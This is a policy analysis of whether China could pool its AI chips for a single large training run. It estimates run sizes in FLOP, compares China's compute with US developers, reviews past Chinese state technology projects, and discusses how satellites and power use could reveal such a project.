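Splitting the work between data centers avoids much of this difficulty. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is particularly easy to split. Some chips run the model on math or programming problems, and others use the scored attempts to adjust its parameters. The chips running the model need a recent copy of it and send back text.

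*TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which one data center adjusted the model and another ran it on chips better suited to inference. Each chip waited 7.8 seconds when all of them fetched the new parameters over the link between the sites. When only the first copy came over that link and the others came from within the data center, two chips waited 2.5 seconds and the rest hardly waited. A long programming task can take a model many minutes, so even the longer wait would often be acceptable. However, if the distant site falls too far behind, its attempts at tasks come from an outdated model and become less useful for training.

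Small sites can contribute because running a model takes much less memory than training it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on about 20 chips with 64 gigabytes each, leaving some memory for the text it is processing. The center with 200 old cards is too small to train the model but could run ten copies of it.

The core pretraining run still needs a large uniform site, as do the parameter adjustments in reinforcement learning, though on fewer chips. How much of the nation's compute a split workload can use therefore depends on the share that goes to the core run:

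largest balanced project = compute at the core site / share of compute for the core run

If Horinger's 81,000 H100e handled all the pretraining, and pretraining took half of the project's compute, the project could use about 160,000 H100e in all. If pretraining took only 30 percent, it could use 270,000. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in very large future clusters to go to reinforcement learning and generating data instead of pretraining. If so, distance would matter less, because a pretraining site of a given size could support a larger project.

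A Chinese project that needed a larger core run would do best to link two or three big sites. For example, Horinger and DeepSeek's planned data center, both in Inner Mongolia, would each have about 80,000 H100e of Huawei chips. Linked at 90 percent efficiency, the two could support a run 1.8 times as large as either could alone. That seems achievable within a few years, given the American tests and the links China is building. Adding hundreds of small centers to the run would take a great deal of work and add little compute.

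The project could also run an inexpensive test of the method before committing to it. Its engineers could train a medium-sized model for a few weeks at one site, repeat the run across two, and compare the training speed and the finished models. If the model trained across two sites learned noticeably less from the same text, they could reserve the second site for reinforcement learning.

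## How large a training run pooling could support

If Beijing pooled half of the AI chips in mainland China and they worked together reasonably well, a 100-day training run could be about five times as large as the one that produced Grok 4, an American model from 2025. This comes from multiplying six numbers:

run size = chips × share pooled × peak speed × utilization × (1 − loss from mixing and distance) × time

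### A middle case

The inputs for a middle case are:

- Chips: 2 million H100e, roughly what data centers in China held at the end of 2025.
- Share pooled: one half, as in *AI 2027*.
- Peak speed: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100e.
- Utilization: 35 percent. This is optimistic, since Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on Nvidia's H800.
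- Loss: 20 percent. NVIDIA lost about 4 percent when it split a run between two cities, and the H2 team's worst mixed cluster lost 23 percent.
- Time: 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

2,000,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 0.8 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Analysts usually count H100 equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, so using the 8-bit figure by mistake would double the answer. A project that did train with 8-bit numbers would probably get less than double the compute. Denain and Wu credit an H800 with about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in such runs, which would raise the middle case to 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Many of China's older chips, such as the A100, can't handle the 8-bit number format that training uses.

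The middle case also assumes a cluster far larger than any in the published tests. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the 1.8 million H100e it counted inside China are 4.5 to 5 million separate chips, because so many of them are weak. Pooling half of that compute, with an average mix of chips, would take more than 2 million chips, while the largest mixed cluster in the published experiments had 2,432. The assumed 20 percent loss is a guess, and probably too low for a cluster of that size.

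### Smaller pools and new chips

The low case uses 300,000 H100e, or 15 percent of the stock. An official at a Chinese state institute expects running finished models to take up the other 85 percent, so a project could gather roughly this much without taking chips that serve users. The total is also about half of the H800s and smuggled Nvidia chips in ChinaTalk's count. With 25 percent utilization and a 40 percent loss, a 100-day run would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

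Directed supply would give the project new chips instead. Eighty percent of Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 390,000 H100e from chips with high-bandwidth memory. These could go to a few large sites, so 30 percent utilization and a 10 percent loss seem reasonable. The training run would then total 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding Huawei's 950PRs, which have slower memory, at 20 percent utilization would raise that to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The run couldn't start until 2027, because Huawei makes the chips throughout the year and data centers need time to install them.

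The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would be better still, if there really are 600,000 of them. Because they are identical Nvidia chips, they could deliver more than four-fifths of the middle case's FLOP with 60 percent of its H100e.

| Chips in the run | H100e | Utilization | Loss | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus alone | 81,000 | 30% | None | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Low case | 300,000 | 25% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁶ |
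| Huawei's 2026 chips with HBM | 390,000 | 30% | 10% | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 40% | 5% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Middle case | 1,000,000 | 35% | 20% | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Half of the stock at the end of 2026 | 1.6 to 1.8 million | 35% | 20% | About 4 × 10²⁷ |

A single existing site could support only a limited training run. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and a 100-day run there would still be slightly smaller than the low case.

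### The input that matters most

Doubling the number of chips, their utilization or the training time doubles the size of the run, but some of these inputs could plausibly vary more than others. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. Its range for the number of chips is somewhat too wide, because the low end adds up ChinaTalk's low estimates for each source inside China and the high end adds up its high estimates.

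| Input | Range | Run size, in 10²⁷ FLOP | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share pooled | 15% to 67% | 0.7 to 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Utilization | 15% to 45% | 1.0 to 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Chips in China | 1.15 to 3.0 million H100e | 1.4 to 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Time | 60 to 150 days | 1.5 to 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 40% to 5% | 1.8 to 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Peak speed | 16-bit to 8-bit training | 2.4 to 3.7 | 1.5 |

The share of compute pooled affects the size of the training run most, and it depends more on politics than on engineering. It is also the main reason the low case is smaller than the middle case. The low case has less than a third as many H100e as the middle case, while its lower utilization and higher loss together reduce the run by less than half.

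Time is the easiest input to increase. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training. A 200-day run would be twice as large, but the model's design would be more than half a year old when it finished, and the chips' owners would have to do without them for twice as long. (Solving the formula for time gives breakout time, how long a state that abandons a compute limit needs to complete a forbidden run.)

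### How these runs compare with frontier models

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low case falls slightly short of that, and the pool in the middle case would match it in three weeks.

Grok 4 is an old point of comparison, though. A limited search found only informal estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. One posted online puts the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming three months of 8-bit training on the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI notes that data on such models has been limited since early 2025.

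Recent trends in training compute offer a rough check on that figure. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, twice the middle case. But growth may have slowed for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even as the company's total compute kept growing.

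The other estimate starts from OpenAI's budget. Denain and Wu estimate that just under a tenth of the company's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI used half of its end-of-2025 compute for research and kept the same proportion, a year of final runs would total about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilization. Training with 8-bit numbers or adding chips during the year would raise that total, and dividing it among several models would make each run smaller. The largest runs of 2026 are therefore probably between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The middle case is in that range, and the low case is well below it.

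### What single American developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
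| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to work out which chips that power would run. A separate calculation in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending, gives 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, which is not a neutral source, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's compute goes to its AI lab.

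With half of China's stock, or 1 million H100e, a pooled project would have had as much compute as Meta and 57 percent as much as OpenAI. This comparison slightly overstates the Chinese project's position, because the American figures cover compute in use, while China's stock includes chips that had not yet been installed.

The comparison has probably become much worse for China since then. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects their computing capacity to grow about fourfold that year. That would give OpenAI around 7 million H100e. Half of China's stock would be 1.6 to 1.8 million, about a quarter as much. Epoch AI also reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes with Google. This equals the entire Chinese stock in the middle case.

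### One run and a lasting research program

A pooled project could match an American developer's largest training run and still fall behind, because the final run is a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Denain and Wu studied two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, which disclosed their spending on research compute in stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the FLOP the runs needed, the likely utilization of the chips, and chip rental prices.

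Final training runs took about 23 percent of spending on research compute at MiniMax and 12 percent at Zhipu, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

In a full year, the middle-case pool could deliver about 8.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the project served no users and gave a tenth of this to final training runs, as OpenAI did with its research spending, it would have about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for them. If it instead used half its chips to serve users and gave a tenth of the rest to final runs, it would have about 4 × 10²⁶, less than Grok 4's training used. The project could complete the 2.4 × 10²⁷ run only if it stopped nearly all its other work for 100 days.

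A project that follows others could skip some experiments. It could read published research, study how American models behave and train on their answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train its own models. Denain and Wu point out that followers should therefore be able to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Zhipu doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The advantage would shrink as the project approached the frontier, where there is less to copy.

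Some smaller experiments would be hard to avoid before the full run. The largest Chinese run described in detail, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the middle case would be more than 200 times larger. OpenAI has historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Engineers would want at least one or two intermediate runs to find out which designs and settings still work. A run a tenth the size of the full one uses little compute by comparison, but it still takes weeks, and the team then has to study the results.

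The project would also need far more training text. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token could be trained on 400 trillion tokens in the middle case, 30 times as many as Pangu Ultra. A larger model would use the same compute on less text. If other models had to generate half of those tokens, and they were the same size and ran at 10 percent utilization, this would take nearly half as much chip time as the training run itself. Smaller models could generate the tokens in less chip time, though the text might be worse.

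For a single run, Beijing could borrow chips and return them afterwards. The middle case needs 2.4 billion H100e-hours, eight times what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese developers use for training in a year. That estimate may well be too low, since it is scaled up from one DeepSeek model and relies on a guess about how many runs other developers make. Even if the true figure were three times as high, most of the borrowed chips would have to come from services that people use every day.

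After returning the chips to their owners, the project would have a strong model but little compute to serve it to users or train its successor. To keep up with American developers that release new models every few months, it would have to retain the chips permanently and claim a large share of each year's new supply.

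## What China's earlier state technology projects show

A pooled AI project would have to keep chips and engineers together for years while companies wanted them for other work. China's government concentrated resources like this to build nuclear weapons and launch a satellite when the country was still poor, and people such as Zhang Yunquan want it to organize AI the same way. Later state projects produced a worldwide navigation system and the world's largest high-speed rail network, but an airliner arrived years late and a chip factory project failed before the factory opened.

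### How the state commands, pays and recruits

In the 1960s the whole-nation system ran on direct orders. In late 1962 the Party leadership put the nuclear program under a commission made up of Premier Zhou Enlai, who led it, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, so if the bomb designers lacked a special explosive or a machine tool, a member could order a ministry to supply it. The state owned the factories and employed the scientists. It could move physicists to a remote desert site, and some vanished from public life. Wang Ganchang, one of the most senior, worked under a false name for seventeen years.

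The Party still commands the most important projects. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping, heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission and runs the country's semiconductor strategy. But money now also comes through investment funds. American Affairs describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) that also requires provinces to contribute. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible achievements while in office, so provinces compete for projects instead of waiting for instructions.

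The state also has to pay to recruit experts it could once simply assign to projects. In 2019 it began offering chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home, according to Reuters. One state institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

Companies have more say than state factories had in the 1960s. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Ben Murphy of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that the new plan promises leading companies more freedom on state projects to choose their technical approach and partners and decide how to spend the money. Murphy thinks Chinese leaders are worried that too many discoveries in state laboratories never become products. He notes that the plan has few specifics.

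A national AI project would therefore probably have a company at its center, as Huawei is at the center of the chip effort. Beijing could order a telecom operator to hand over a data center, but it would have a harder time getting good ideas from researchers by giving orders.

### The projects compared

| Project | Start and first result | Years behind the first to do it | Main customer | Foreign help or parts | Cost |
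|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1955 to 1964 | 19 | The military | Soviet designs and equipment until 1960 | About $4 billion in 1957 prices |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1960 to 1967 | 15 | The military | Very little | No separate figure |
| First satellite | 1965 to 1970 | 13 | The state | Very little | No reliable figure |
| BeiDou navigation, worldwide | 1994 to 2020 | 25 | The military, then the public | Some early components | About $10 billion |
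| High-speed rail | 2004 to 2008 | 44 | The railway ministry | Japanese and European train designs | Total railway debt of about 6 trillion yuan |
| C919 airliner | 2008 to 2023 | 35, counting from the Airbus A320 | State-owned airlines | Engines and many other systems | $49 to 72 billion in state support |
| Wuhan Hongxin chip factory | 2017, abandoned in 2021 | Never produced | Commercial chip buyers | Dutch lithography machine | About 15 billion yuan |
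| EUV lithography | 2019 to a prototype in 2025 | 24 | Chinese chipmakers | Salvaged Dutch and Japanese parts | Not public |

In every case, another country or company had already shown that the goal was possible. The cost figures are rough and don't all measure the same thing. The airliner figure, an estimate by Scott Kennedy of CSIS, includes several kinds of state support, while the rail figure includes debt for ordinary lines.

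China was still poor when it built its atomic bomb. John Lewis and Xue Litai, who wrote a history of the program, estimated that it cost slightly more than China's entire defense budgets for 1957 and 1958 combined. The Soviet Union refused in 1959 to deliver a sample bomb it had promised, and withdrew its advisers the next year. The program continued through a famine that killed tens of millions of people. China's leaders were able to put the bomb ahead of everything else and did so, but that is weak evidence of whether today's leaders would slow down popular apps to train a model.

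The hydrogen bomb is the more interesting case for AI because its design was secret. Chinese physicists knew that such a bomb worked but had to discover how. In 1960 a small theoretical group at the Institute of Atomic Energy started on the problem while the main weapons institute worked on the atomic bomb. In 1965 officials moved the group into the weapons institute, where theorists pursued several designs. That autumn the physicist Yu Min took a team to Shanghai to use one of the country's fastest computers, and they found a workable design within about three months. China tested its hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb, the shortest gap of any nuclear power.

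The bomb project shows that the state can run a research program when the solution is unknown, and can pursue competing ideas within it. A merged AI laboratory could do the same, which weakens the argument that pooling must reduce variety. The bomb designers had a big advantage, though, because a final test would show whether they had succeeded. An AI laboratory can compare its model with others, but people often disagree about which abilities matter most.

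BeiDou's planners divided the project into stages, covering first China and its surroundings, then the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020. Each stage gave the military something useful even if the next one was late. When foreign supplies of atomic clocks for the satellites became unreliable, Chinese institutes developed their own. The government also created demand by requiring many trucks and buses to carry BeiDou receivers.

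High-speed rail best shows what a single buyer can do. In 2004 the railway ministry let only a few Chinese trainmakers negotiate with foreign suppliers, and required the suppliers to share their technology. Siemens lost the first round after asking too much, and returned the following year with a much lower price. By the end of 2024 China had about 48,000 kilometers of high-speed line. The same concentrated power also made corruption easy. Liu Zhijun, the minister who drove the expansion, received a suspended death sentence for bribery in 2013, two years after a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people.

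A national AI project couldn't bargain with Nvidia in this way, because the US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. It could bargain with Chinese chipmakers, but their production capacity is limited.

The C919 passenger jet had to meet the needs of airlines, which care about fuel, reliability and spare parts. COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer, planned the first flight for 2014, but it took place in 2017. When the C919 first carried paying passengers in 2023, Airbus had already been delivering a more efficient version of its competing jet for seven years. The C919's engines come from an American-French company, and the US government suspended their export for several weeks in 2025. COMAC delivered only about 15 of the planes that year, after once planning for 75. Even with a large budget and state airlines as customers, COMAC couldn't quickly catch up with competitors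 that kept improving their planes.

### The chip funds and the factory in Wuhan

China's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has had three rounds since 2014, with a combined capital of nearly 690 billion yuan (almost $100 billion). It bought shares in companies in every part of the industry. China's supply of AI chips now depends on several of them, including SMIC and the memory makers Yangtze Memory and CXMT.

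In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the fund's head, Ding Wenwu, and several people who had managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, who had led the heavily indebted chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes. It is hard to tell how much the corruption slowed the industry. The funds wasted money but also helped create real companies, and nobody knows how those companies would have done without the funds.

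Wuhan Hongxin achieved far less. Its founders, who had no record in chipmaking, promised in 2017 to invest 128 billion yuan and make some of China's most advanced chips. A district government backed them. The founders hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, and bought a lithography machine from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. They then pledged the unused machine to a bank as security for a loan. The private shareholder had contributed almost none of the capital it had promised. The district took over the company in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff early the next year.

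Local officials could claim credit for attracting the factory long before anyone could test whether it worked. The same incentive led western provinces to build data centers that few customers wanted. A central project built around DeepSeek or Huawei would be safer from this kind of fraud, since both have made working products. But if Beijing asked provinces to contribute computing centers, some would probably exaggerate what they had.

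### Building lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer. China's best chip factories use machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To print the smallest features with DUV, they have to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength and can print such features with fewer exposures. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

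The Chinese EUV project is perhaps the modern project most similar to the bomb program. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Some of them work under false names, as Wang Ganchang did. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers on the project, and keeps its own teams apart so that few people know the whole plan. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while cameras film their desks, and earn a bonus when they succeed.

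China's prototype EUV machine fills almost an entire factory floor. It generates EUV light, but it had produced no working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025. The team used parts from old ASML machines, bought secondhand and sometimes through intermediaries, along with restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The mirrors are the biggest problem, because China has none as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though it had no finished machine to copy.

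No working chip had yet been reported in October 2026, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which relays the Korea Herald. That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, about 3 percent of the roughly 500 a commercial machine needs. The true share may be lower, because Tom's Hardware suspects in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that the company measured the light at the source, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected it and some has been lost. Light sources in early ASML machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, seven years before the first commercial chips made with EUV.

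In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) to improve its prototype source, the Russian technology site iXBT reports. Its founder says the source can already be used for inspecting chips and developing the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. These companies make only one part of a machine, and the secret project in Shenzhen may be well ahead of them. But China's chipmakers don't appear to expect these efforts to succeed soon. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, acknowledged in October that China still depends on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

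DUV has gone better under Aishengna, the merged company that supporters of central planning cite. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in Shanghai in 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of capital. It absorbed teams from SMEE, a lithography company founded in 2002, and from Yuliangsheng, which has ties to Huawei. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that, less than three years after it was set up, Aishengna had begun producing immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV tool. The plan was for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), the first five had reached customers by the end of July.

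The merger may have helped, but it doesn't explain all the progress, because Yuliangsheng was already testing a prototype and SMEE had two decades of experience. According to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, SMEE's simpler dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers. The new machines still need testing and are far behind ASML's best. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase warned that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, and that making these is much harder than building a few that work.

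### What the state has done in AI

Beijing has already tried to organize AI companies into a team. In 2017 the science ministry made Baidu responsible for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech, and it later added more companies. Each was supposed to build a platform that others in its field could use. The ministry divided the work by subject and never asked the companies to build one model together.

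In July 2023 officials chose six companies to help write national standards for large language models under the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to MERICS, they were Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba. That same month Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou, founded DeepSeek. A year and a half later its models were better known around the world than those of any company on the list. The officials' choices were reasonable, since Alibaba's models are also among China's best. But they chose companies that were already large, and they could not have chosen DeepSeek because it did not yet exist.

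State laboratories were early to build large models. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei trained a version of PanGu with 200 billion parameters on Ascend chips. The same year the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry support, announced WuDao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although it used only some of them for each token. Neither model had much influence outside research. The laboratories may have contributed more through the people who worked on their models. Tang Jie, who led the work on WuDao, also helped found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, another WuDao researcher, later founded Moonshot.

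That fits RAND's judgment that private companies drove most of the growth in Chinese AI, but that state support made them more competitive. A state that trains researchers and lets them leave for private companies can do well without a national project, and those researchers might do less if they had to stay.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a more recent state effort in Wuhan as an alternative path to artificial general intelligence. The effort has two parts. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into the city's factories, services and research. The three host Zidong Taichu, a model that handles images and other data as well as text, and whose third version reportedly has 100 billion parameters. In 2022 Peking University helped set up a separate institute in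 the same zone to build a "social simulator", a virtual society of AI agents meant to help officials predict and manage how people behave.

Researchers there believe that AI will become general by learning from interaction with the real world or a close simulation of it. Hannas and colleagues think this approach could prove much more important than DeepSeek's early work. The results so far mostly measure activity. By September 2024 the city's AI computing center reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. These numbers don't measure how capable the model is, and a limited search found no test comparing Zidong Taichu 3.0 with DeepSeek's models.

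The Wuhan project also had little compute. The center that hosts Zidong Taichu reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, which equals about 400 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. At the same efficiency, the Wuhan center would have needed about nine months to train that model. The project's results therefore can't show what the Chinese state would achieve with half the country's chips.

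The Wuhan project shows how the state tends to spend on AI research. Hannas and colleagues identify the two groups behind it as China's two largest state-funded blocs working on AGI. Officials put both in the same development zone but let them build separate institutes around different ideas. They also support research that draws on neuroscience. Beijing may have good reasons to try several approaches, but it would have to stop doing so, or at least sharply cut support for some of them, to put most of its compute behind one model.

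### How much of this applies to a frontier model

A bomb that works is still useful 19 years after someone else's. A language model that is a few years old is worth little if everyone can download a better one. If the compute used for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, then

compute needed at the end = compute needed at the start × 5^(years of delay)

A project that took 18 months to assemble its chips would face a target 11 times larger than when it started. After three years, the target would be 125 times larger. Over the nine years that China needed for the atomic bomb, it would grow about 2 million times larger, but such growth can't last that long. The C919 is a better guide than the bomb because its competitors kept improving while COMAC developed it. But airliner designs change over decades, so COMAC had years to recover from its mistakes.

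This comparison exaggerates China's difficulty if it assumes a national project would start from nothing. Chinese companies have followed American ones closely for several years and already have models, data and engineers. A project that took over one of their programs would be more like the hydrogen bomb effort in 1964, when the laboratories were already built and staffed. But officials might slow the program down while reorganizing it. Private Chinese laboratories have shown they can work toward a goal that changes every few months, which no state project has had to do.

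Beijing might also have a fixed goal, such as a model that could find weaknesses in a particular kind of military software or do most of the work of a weapons engineer. Such a model would still be valuable if an American company had built one two years earlier, unless the other side had used those two years to build defenses.

A frontier model suits a state project better than an airliner does in one way. COMAC has to build every plane well and cheaply, but a laboratory needs only one successful training run and can then copy the finished parameters as often as it likes. The state could therefore tolerate waste that would ruin a manufacturer, as it did when it built the atomic bomb. It would still need chips to run the copies, and would have to spend more on them as the number of users grew.

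Supporters of a national project have a good reply to the objection about moving targets, which is that the state could concentrate on chips, power and data centers and leave designing the model to a company. These jobs look much more like China's past successes. Engineers know what a good data center needs, state-owned operators can order dozens of them, and builders get better with repetition, much as they did with railways. Chipmakers also have a clear target, since memory and processors better than China's are already on sale elsewhere. A factory that takes ten years to match today's best foreign one would still be useful.

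The reply seems right for data centers, which China already builds quickly. As with BeiDou, the state can guarantee a market for chips while their quality is poor. But an AI project needs hundreds of thousands of good chips a year, far more than the few dozen satellites in a navigation system. The lithography record also suggests that going from a working prototype to reliable production takes much longer than announcements imply. The state's patience would therefore matter mainly if the decisive advances in AI come in the 2030s.

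None of the successes involved taking large amounts of equipment from private companies that were using it. The bomb program drew on factories that the state already owned, the railway ministry bought new trains for its own tracks, and BeiDou's builders launched new satellites. These successes are precedents for directing new chips to one project, but they are weak evidence that Beijing could collect chips from Alibaba and Tencent without years of argument, even if it has the legal power to do so.

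The famous projects are also a biased sample. People remember China's 1970 satellite but rarely the crewed spacecraft planned at about the same time and canceled in 1972. The Y-10, a Chinese airliner that first flew in 1980, never entered service. The China Star, a homegrown train, passed 320 kilometers an hour in a 2002 test, but the railway ministry dropped it in favor of foreign designs. In 2003 a Shanghai professor won state funding for a chip called Hanxin, which turned out to be a foreign chip with the label sanded off.

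Looking only at famous projects can greatly overstate the state's success rate. Suppose the state started 40 big projects and 10 succeeded. If eight of the successes became famous but only four of the failures did, two-thirds of the famous projects would be successes, compared with a quarter of all projects. Secrecy makes the true rate even harder to estimate, because a failed military project may stay classified forever. Foreign coverage has the opposite bias, because a scandal like Wuhan Hongxin attracts more attention than a state program that quietly meets its goals.

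## How outsiders would notice a pooled project

China kept the names of some of its leading nuclear weapons designers secret for years, but a pooled AI project would be harder to hide. It would take chips that private companies are waiting for, and it could use more electricity than a large nuclear reactor produces. Outsiders might still fail to recognize it, because most of what it would do already happens in China for other reasons.

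The table gives rough estimates of how long each sign would take to become public. Shared scheduling has no row because Beijing already runs it publicly.

| Form of pooling | Sign | Innocent explanation | Delay before the public sees it | Who could see it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed supply | One buyer gets chips while others wait | Chips are scarce, and some customers ordered earlier | 1 to 6 months | Chip buyers and their investors |
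| Directed supply | Large state tenders | Construction of the national computing network | Weeks, or never if the purchase is secret | Researchers who read procurement records |
| Directed supply | Gaps in trade records | Smuggling for many separate buyers | 9 months to 3 years | Trade-data researchers |
| Directed supply to a central site | Construction, substations and cooling | The general building boom | 1 to 6 months after work starts | Satellite analysts |
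| Split workload | Common training software | Many developers are moving to Huawei chips | 3 to 12 months | Software developers |
| Split workload | Rising cloud prices | Export rules and growing use of AI | Days to weeks | Cloud customers |
| Split workload or single spread-out run | Dedicated links | The national computing network | Months to years | Telecom companies and intelligence services |
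| Any | Researchers changing employer | Ordinary hiring or a commercial alliance | 1 to 6 months | Colleagues and rival companies |
| Any | Fewer papers and model releases | Ordinary secrecy or a shortage of chips | 6 months to 2 years | Anyone who counts them |

### One large site or twenty ordinary ones

A central site would be the easiest form of pooling to see because of its power use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the facility, including cooling, roughly doubles that:

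1,000,000 chips × 700 watts × 2 = 1.4 gigawatts

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar ratio, 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Chinese chips would need more power for the same compute. Horinger's computers use 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, so a million H100e of the same chips would need 2.1 gigawatts before cooling. The Tianwan zone in *AI 2027* runs 2 million H100e on 2 gigawatts, but it would need more than twice that power with Horinger's chips.

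Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the typical features: large flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across.

Epoch AI, for example, studied the Horinger site using seven high-resolution satellite images. They show workers clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building in operation by June 2025, 20 months later. The main evidence that the building was running was a colored smear on some of its cooling fans. A satellite can record each color at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave colored traces. Later images showed water vapor above the towers, and cars parked outside another building when it opened. Someone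 watching the site from the start would have had more than a year's warning before the first building was running.

But analysts knew where to look, because construction began with an official ceremony. FAS says that commercial satellite images are much better for following a known site than for finding a new one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) relies on a single study for the smallest data center that satellites can reliably find. That study's software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s.

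A 1.4-gigawatt site would be far above that limit. With a million H100s, it would have twelve times Horinger's compute and would stand out even in a building boom. But size will become a weaker sign as other data centers grow. Epoch AI finds that the size of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site in two years would be more than ten times the size of today's largest.

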